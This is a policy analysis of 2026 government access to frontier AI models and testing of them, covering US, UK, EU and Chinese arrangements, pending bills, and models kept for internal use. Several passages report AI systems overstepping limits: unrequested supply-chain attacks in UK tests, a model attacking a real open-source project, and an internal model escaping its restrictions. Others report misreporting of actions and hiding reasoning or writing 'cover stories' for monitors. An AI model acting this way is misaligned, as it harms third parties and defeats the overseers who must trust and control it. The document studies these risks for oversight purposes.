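- Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The post assigns the force to coordinate federal work on AI and the government's dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It does not give the force power to test a model, see CAISSI's results or delay a release. The force's four leaders keep the considerable powers of their own offices, but none of them runs the Commerce Department or NIST. AP does not identify the force as the office in its report, though the White House mentioned the force when asked about CAISSI.

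Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told AP that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. The choice of an intelligence chief and the June halt both support that interpretation. Ferguson's inclusion is slight evidence against it, because his commission ordinarily works on consumer protection.

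### Inquiries by Congress

Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the announcement about testing agreements, and the block on reports. On 16 October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that Lutnick's department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). She set a deadline of 6 November. The announcement does not mention CAISI, but the committee oversees NIST.

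Khanna and Lofgren could only make requests, because members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas on their own. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers from January 2027. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, government technology, and ties between the White House and the industry, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested that Congress will issue a large number of subpoenas.

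Democrats have not agreed who would lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December. A single committee could oversee the whole process from CAISSI's tests of a model to an export order, which would otherwise be split among several committees. Existing committees could start sooner because they already have staff.

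A subpoena would help most with written records, such as the June instruction to stop publishing. The administration could still claim that some communications are privileged, and several generations of models might be released before the courts ruled on that claim.

### Bills on testing and pausing models

The bill on the centre itself that has advanced furthest is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte. The House science committee approved it 29–0 in June, according to the committee's Republicans. It would establish the centre in law within NIST, rename it again and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million.

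The bill, as set out in House Science Committee Republicans' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would secure the centre for only five years and keep testing voluntary. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. Information that companies provide would be exempt from FOIA. It could not be made public without their consent, and no government could use it to regulate them. These terms would encourage developers to take part, but would also let a company keep some evidence out of a published report on its own model.

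The bill does more to help the director communicate with the White House than to protect the director from dismissal. The director would have a place in White House meetings on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would formalize contact that AP described as informal. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill does not limit the grounds for dismissal, so it would not have prevented Burns's removal.

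Congress could go further and require publication, but a legal requirement would not guarantee it. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is legally required to post its annual reports online, yet it removed them from public view in 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to compile the military's weaknesses from the reports.

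Other proposals would make outside checks compulsory or let the government suspend AI development. In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, and would give CAISI $300 million over three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). It would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In July the pair turned part of the draft into the Frontier Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a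 company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, the bill would cover systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would place a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

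| Proposal | Who would decide | On what evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | The centre's director, but only on what to test and publish | Voluntary tests | No power over releases, so nothing to appeal |
| Frontier Act | Commerce secretary | Signs of "imminent catastrophic risk"; licensed assessors would examine companies | No special procedure reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | A judgment that the system could cause catastrophic harm | No special procedure reported |
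| Senate draft | Federal government; office unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sanders–Casar ban, announced in September | Congress, by banning "superintelligence" outright | Whether a system meets the bill's definition | Unclear |

A company can usually ask a federal court to review an agency's final order, even if the statute creates no special appeal. But the ruling may come too late. The June export controls ended after 18 days, before any court had ruled on them. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that ignored an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, or $360 million over 18 days. Most companies would obey first and sue later, so a quick hearing would help them more than a right to sue.

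These proposals are weakest on evidence. The June draft defines "catastrophic" risk fairly exactly, as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage, but someone still has to judge whether a model presents that risk. If that judgment rests on CAISI's tests, it matters much more who can edit its findings, because changing a sentence could help to shut a company down or keep a dangerous model running. The draft's licensed auditors would be more independent of the White House, but the developers would hire them.

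None of these bills had become law by the start of December. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new Democratic majorities are too small to override a veto on their own, so a testing law will probably need Trump's signature or substantial Republican support.

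## Access for the United Kingdom, the European Union and other governments

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does much the same work as the American testing centre with about eight times the funding, and it still publishes results. It has no legal power to demand a model from a developer. The European Union has had that power since 2 August 2026, but its cybersecurity agency did not get a Mythos model until September, five months after British testers did. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1, which it had not given to any organisation outside the United States.

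### The British institute

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests leading models before release, advises British and allied policymakers, and awards research grants. DSIT plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30, slightly less than the £66 million for 2025/26.

Developers give the AI Security Institute access to test their models voluntarily. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The government replied that existing regulators are best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A medical regulator can assess a diagnostic tool this way once hospitals have it, but the approach doesn't cover an unreleased model that nobody in Britain is using yet.

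The institute relies instead on its skill at testing. A developer that cooperates gets skilled testing free and can tell customers about it. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, from the American think tank CEPA, reports that the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes its methods through Inspect, its open-source testing software. Since December 2025 the institute has also coordinated a ten-member network on the science of AI testing, which includes the United States, the EU, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

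This worked well for a long time. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

### Mythos Preview on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute published its results on Mythos Preview in April, within days of Anthropic's announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

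The harder test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Testers gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

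Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the average number of steps is the better measure of progress. The institute also noted that the simulated network had no defenders watching it and no defensive software, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access to the network, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

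The model failed on another simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack a power station. In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between, so a process that reviews a model only once, just before release, could miss this kind of improvement.

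### The September report on GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. The testers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers for the tests. These are separate filters that normally block dangerous requests and answers.

The institute reported on 28 September that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. In 29.2% of runs it completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, tampering with software that others depend on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%. These figures come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The tests were simulated, and the rate is little evidence of how often a customer's copy, with the classifiers on, would do the same.

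OpenAI's own measurements had shown the opposite. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of numbers may be correct, since a model can behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. But anyone who read only OpenAI's launch announcement would have thought Astra was much better behaved than Sol. Socket notes that the announcement left out unflattering results from independent testers, though OpenAI included them in the longer system card.

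The AI Security Institute had a good reason to use a simulation. In July, during one of the institute's evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic said the attack failed, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The institute said it had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' classifiers, in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs. OpenAI, writing about what appears to be the same exercise, said that two of the 19 events the institute identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models.

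On 23 October the institute published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026). They replayed the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were not real. It often went ahead even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

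A White House official could reasonably cite the July incident against letting more organisations run powerful models with the filters off. But the incident is a weak reason to restrict such tests to Americans, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's own evaluations also led to attacks on real organisations in 2026.

### What publication added

American officials may have run equally good tests on the same models, but the public can't tell. CAISI had largely stopped publishing in June, and the White House kept even the outline of its review framework private. A columnist at Semafor suspected that the government was keeping very little secret, because it did not yet have much of a method. Readers can judge the British methods because the British reports give the number of attempts, the budget, the comparison models and the reasons for caution.

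British officials also used the results quickly. A week after Anthropic's announcement, the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* reported that the institute had found Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before. The letter also included the institute's estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier estimate of eight. Companies without access to Mythos could use these findings to decide how much to spend on security.

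The institute still chooses what it publishes, and it is slower to answer to Parliament than to the public. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained on 7 September that his committee of MPs had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for a reply, and was then offered a date when members were away.

### The models that Britain did not get

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first major model a developer had kept from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get it. Anthropic gave no public reason. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Byrne that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside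 the United States had the model.

Retaliation against UK AISI seems an unlikely reason for the exclusion, although the timing is suspicious because the institute had reported in August on the misbehaviour of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in its laboratory. A company that wanted to punish one critical tester would not have needed to exclude every other foreign organisation too. OpenAI, whose models also appeared in that report, let the institute test Astra at about the same time.

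A better explanation emerged three weeks later, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their new models with the British until American officials had tested them. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two further GPT-6 models from OpenAI, Sol and Luna, all launched on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays the report and quotes an unnamed senior US official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation.

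The official's statement is hard to reconcile with what had happened before, unless the policy only gives American testers access first. In that case, the British could still test Astra before its release if the Americans had finished early enough. Even a short delay matters, though, because if a developer finishes a model four weeks before launch and American officials take three of them, the British have only one week for testing.

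Opinions differ on how much Britain has lost. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thinks Washington now treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and says it is "unserious" for Britain to have a strategy that depends on UK AISI for more than two years. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a worrying precedent and said the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, the United States also loses by excluding British testers, because they find problems in American products that CAISI may lack the staff to find.

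By 12 October the institute had access to the latest generation of models, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he expressed confidence in the arrangement but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The evidence so far fits an interruption in access better than the lasting exclusion McBride had predicted.

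### The European Union's legal powers

The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and that governments should make testing compulsory. The EU's AI Act comes close to this for general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if it wants to investigate a Europe-wide risk.

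Suppose the European Commission wants to know whether a model could break into a power company's network. It asks the developer for its test results and receives a two-page summary. After consulting a board of national representatives, it can request access to the model through a programming interface, or further access, including to source code, and it can appoint outside experts to run the tests. If they find a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

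A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* attributes them to Article 55, but that article sets out developers' duties.

The Act has two practical weaknesses. First, it applies to models that a developer places on the European market, so a company that gives a model only to American partners can argue that the model isn't covered. Second, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act, started with a team of 36, according to The Next Web. Article 92 allows the use of outside experts, partly to make up for the small team, but most people with the right skills already work for a developer or for a body such as UK AISI.

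### ENISA's wait for Mythos

The EU body that eventually got access to Mythos was ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency in Greece. ENISA helps Europe defend its networks and does not enforce the AI Act. It needed the model for defense, as banks did.

European officials began pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos in the spring. On 7 May the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had held "four or five meetings" with the company, and Spain had asked Brussels for more coordination on the model, according to *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Thirty members of the European Parliament sent a letter that month demanding access for ENISA. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI gave the EU access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model in May. Regnier warned that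 once the AI Office had its enforcement powers, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Anthropic agreed in principle to provide access to Mythos at the end of May, after Commission officials visited it in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. ENISA would participate as a partner under Anthropic's conditions, whereas a regulator using Article 92 would set the terms itself.

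The two sides then had to settle those conditions. The EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides also discussed how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European bodies used the model, according to the Financial Times, as cited in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. This is a real difficulty for a cybersecurity agency because, to look for flaws in a confidential EU network, it has to give the model the network's code, and an American company that monitors the model for misuse might see the code too.

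On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Neither he nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received, so outsiders don't know whether the model's safeguards were on. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that the agency did not get version 5.1.

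The Commission has not said whether the AI Act made a difference. The agreement in principle came two months before the Act's enforcement powers took effect, when Anthropic knew they were coming, and the model arrived less than six weeks after they did. The threat of enforcement may have helped. It can't be the main explanation for the gap between the two companies, though, because both faced the same law and OpenAI gave ENISA Astra within about a week of its release. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) adds that the agency had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber.

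### Who decided

Anthropic's delay was partly due to the US government. Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, according to CNBC, as cited in Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, a Romanian report that also draws on CNBC, says the US government at first opposed giving the model to any foreign government because it wanted to keep its lead.

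No published American rule required such permission at the time. Trump had not yet signed Executive Order 14409, and the export-control directive came about two weeks later. Anthropic had been in talks with the White House about its partner list since April and may have seen permission as a practical necessity. The reports of American opposition suggest that the company was not simply making an excuse, although blaming a refusal on the government is convenient for a company.

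| Model | UK AISI | EU bodies | Who is reported to have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Access before release, April | Offer in principle, late May | Anthropic for the UK; US permission for the EU (Mint) |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No report of access to this version | Access in May | OpenAI |
| Mythos 5 | Testing it in July | Testing it by 10 September | Anthropic, under US export controls in June |
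| Mythos 5.1 | No access before release | No access by 10 September | Anthropic, which gave no reason |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release | Access about a week after release | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Reportedly held back for US testing | No report | ONCD, by request (ITPro) |

Other governments had less to bargain with. Anthropic's exclusion of foreign organisations from Mythos 5.1 applied to Canada, Japan, India and Germany as well as Britain. Canada belongs to the testing network that UK AISI coordinates, but membership does not entitle a country to access any model. The Bank of Canada discussed Mythos with the country's lenders in April. This shows that it was worried about the model, but not that it asked for or received access.

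China reportedly asked Anthropic for a trial of Mythos in April, and the company refused. It would very likely have refused regardless of what the US government wanted, since it had already accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models. But Anthropic sells to European banks, so it has a strong commercial reason to agree to a request from ENISA. A long delay in giving ENISA access is therefore better evidence of American influence than the refusal to China.

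### Access that another government can end

The June directive applied to citizens of allied and hostile countries alike. Two days later the European Commission said the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Export controls distinguish between citizens and foreigners by design, so the complaint was political and had little legal force.

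After the shutdown, approved American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. But UK AISI was running the model in its July evaluation, so Britain had either kept its access or regained it at least five weeks before ENISA got the model. This special treatment was valuable and lasted until the next model in the series.

European law would not have solved the problem. If the Commission demanded access to a model under Article 92 while the Commerce Department refused a licence, the developer would have to break one law or the other. The EU could fine the developer and order the model off its market, but the United States could bring criminal charges against executives who live there, so almost any American company would obey Washington. The Commission would end up punishing the developer without getting to test the model. A British statute would run into the same difficulty,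 and Britain would have less leverage because its market is smaller.

The AI Act is more useful when the US government is indifferent and the company is merely reluctant. It may also help a developer persuade American officials to give permission, since a fine of 3% of turnover would hurt an American business.

Researchers at Oxford warned Parliament in July that Britain could not rely on access to the most advanced models (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*). The government has committed £1.6 billion to domestic AI, with £1.1 billion for hardware and £500 million for investment in British companies. This is unlikely to produce a rival to Mythos, since Amazon alone had put at least $13 billion into Anthropic by June.

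A government can avoid the risk altogether by holding a model's weights on its own computers. The strongest models it can obtain this way are open-weight ones from Chinese companies. They are weaker than the withheld American models, and a security agency would want to examine one carefully before using it on a government network.

### Official review in China

Chinese law gives officials a formal role before a chatbot reaches the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing about the algorithm for any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. During inspections, developers must explain their training data and algorithms to officials and give them technical help.

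In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a document that set numerical requirements for the assessment. A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of the questions it should refuse. Most of the listed risks concern what the model tells people, such as political content, discrimination and false information. Neither document sets a test for a model's ability to break into computers.

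The 2023 measures also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. The measures therefore do not show how much officials know about the strongest models inside Chinese companies, or whether security agencies get early access through private requests like those American officials have made.

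## Models that are never scheduled for release

China's 2023 rules exempt models that developers never offer to the public, and many American and European rules have a similar gap. The gap mattered more in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI shelved a model weeks before its planned launch and staff at two companies said some of their employers' systems might never be safe to release.

### The models held back in autumn 2026

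On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to work on harder tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned tasks without checking first.

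Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more persistent on difficult tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised actions. Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. That leaves open what standard applies to use by its own staff, and whether they still use the model.

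The following week, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by another unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, though OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians can therefore verify some of the model's work without using it, but they can't learn from a correct proof whether the model can also hack into a bank.

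In November, Mills reported a debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or even stop training new ones. Part of the worry was about monitoring. Developers have long had models write out their reasoning so that a person or another program can spot a bad plan before the model carries it out. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for whoever was checking.

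The sources are anonymous, and some disagree with their employers' plans. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developers intended.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The company said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the companies have much stronger models than the public does, or mentions showing those models to a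 government.

Democrats in Congress reacted quickly. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. One solution under discussion in the industry is to keep the models inside the companies and sell limited products based on them for business, science and mathematics. Researchers warn that internal testing and use also carry risks, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

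### Anthropic's Model 2

The best-documented internal-only model is Anthropic's Model 2. Anthropic disclosed the model in August, in its *Risk Report* (2026), and wrote that it had no current plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use it "heavily" for coding, longer tasks it carries out on its own, and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell, including Model 2.

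The AI blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, about a month's progress. However, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. So Model 2 may not be far ahead overall, but its lead seems larger in the work that produces the next model.

Anthropic did not intend to release Model 2, so it did not run its full set of tests on the model, according to Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*. It still reviewed the model before allowing internal use and found its alignment no worse than Mythos 5's. But the company was less confident in its overall assessment than it had been in earlier reports, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

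Outside checks were limited. The research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in the part of the report on misalignment but did not test the models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms next time because Anthropic has since promised independent evaluators more access.

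METR had argued in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) for assessing a whole company periodically, rather than one model at its public release. A check tied to release would never cover Model 2, for example, but assessors visiting every few months would at least find it in use.

### The American order's missing date

Suppose that Northfield, the imaginary company whose model N-1 passed the secret threshold under Executive Order 14409, now cancels N-1's release and uses the model to write code and training data for a successor, N-2.

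Section 3(b)(i) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, lets developers ask the government whether "model(s) under development" are covered frontier models. It does not mention release, so Northfield can still ask. N-1 could be a covered frontier model even if nobody outside the company ever used it, because the designation depends on what the model can do.

The difficulty is in the next clause, which gives the government access for the 30 days before the date on which developers plan to "release such models to other trusted partners". While Northfield had a partner release set for 1 October, officials could start work on 1 September. Without a planned release, the 30-day period has no start date.

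The clause could mean two things for N-1. On a narrow reading, it does not cover the model, because it describes only access before a release. On a broad reading, the 30-day limit protects companies from launch delays, so it has no purpose without a launch, and Northfield could agree to give officials access for a year. The narrow reading fits the wording better, because the planned release defines the period. The word "other" suggests that the government is itself a trusted partner, but that does not supply a date either.

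In practice, the choice of reading matters less than whether Northfield offers N-1 to the government. It can do so under either reading, or through a testing agreement or contract unrelated to the order. Officials can also ask for the model. Section 2(c)(iii) directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals get covered frontier models "where appropriate". But officials have to know the model exists before they can ask for it, and Northfield can refuse.

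A company's plans can also change. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview internally, and with an even smaller group of outsiders, before giving it to the Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quotes an Anthropic official as saying that the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available. If Northfield changed its mind about N-1 after a year, the 30 days would begin only then, and its engineers would already have been using the model for that whole year.

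### N-1 under European and state law

The EU's AI Act provides much stronger enforcement powers than the American order, but most of its duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market. The Act defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Northfield's engineers in California are not customers, so their use of N-1 probably doesn't place it on the market.

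However, Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, excludes a developer's own model from these duties if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Northfield might struggle to meet that test. If N-1 wrote much of the training data for N-2, and Northfield sells N-2 in Europe, a regulator could fairly call N-1 essential to the product. Under the recital, models with systemic risk, roughly the most powerful ones, should also always be subject to the relevant obligations.

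Northfield has a good answer, however. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", and building N-2 is research and development. If a model never reaches the market, this exclusion never ends. The American order has much the same flaw. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but can't override its articles, so Northfield would probably win the argument over N-1. The European Commission could still learn something about N-1 later, because Northfield would have to document the origin of N-2's training data.

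California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers internal use of models. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its safety measures before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally".

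If Northfield is large enough, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. So the state would probably receive some information about the risk from N-1, even if Northfield never released the model.

The word "any" weakens this duty, because a company that tests less has less to summarise. Anthropic's treatment of Model 2 shows that a developer may well test less when it plans no release. The summaries are confidential, and California gets no access to the model. Kwon and Casper identify companies' greater knowledge of their own systems as one of the main obstacles to oversight.

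California also requires developers to report certain serious incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An incident in which a model wrote a false explanation to hide a failed coding task might not meet the risk condition, even though the same behaviour could hide something worse.

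New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law on internal use but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Like California, New York will depend on what developers tell it.

### Whether any government has tested these models

None of the accounts cited here of GPT-6.1 Astra or Model 2 reports that a government tested either model or kept access to it. This is only weak evidence that no government did, because the American testing centre had largely stopped publishing in June and companies do not always announce such tests.

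Of the two models, GPT-6.1 Astra is more likely to have reached officials. OpenAI shelved it only weeks before the planned launch, and an unnamed American official had said that the government's policy was to test every new frontier model before release. If the government followed that policy, its testers either already had the model or were about to get it. After cancelling the launch, OpenAI could close any testing account on its own servers, but it would have to rely on an agency to delete any copy the agency held.

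Model 2 had no launch to prompt a review. Anthropic's promise in June to give American officials expanded early access might cover Model 2. But "early" normally means before a release, so the promise, like the order, may or may not apply to models that are never scheduled for release.

The closest public precedent is from the UK, where the AI Security Institute in May tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had not announced. So companies will sometimes share an unannounced version, though in this case selected customers already had the model it was based on.

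### A company with a model that nobody else has examined

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives reasons to worry about internal use. It predicts that companies will use their most capable systems internally first, especially for AI research. If such a system had goals its developers did not intend, it could tamper with the code, data or safety tests used to build its successors. People would check a smaller share of the work as AI did more of it.

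The report's other main worry is that a company's leaders could gain great power that no competitor or government is prepared to check, even if no model misbehaves. If AI research speeds up, the company could build a large lead over everyone else. Outsiders might not notice, because they mostly judge progress by the products they can buy.

Two incidents from 2026 support the concern about control. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, Mint reports. At Anthropic, thezvi counts 141,006 times that a model had unintended internet access during an evaluation, including three in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when problems at OpenAI prompted a large review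 of past tests.

These failures show that companies can lose track of what their models are doing, but none is an example of a model sabotaging its successor. Nobody has published such an example from a company's real research. Model 2's lead on the general index is modest, far from the runaway advantage that Stix and colleagues describe. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

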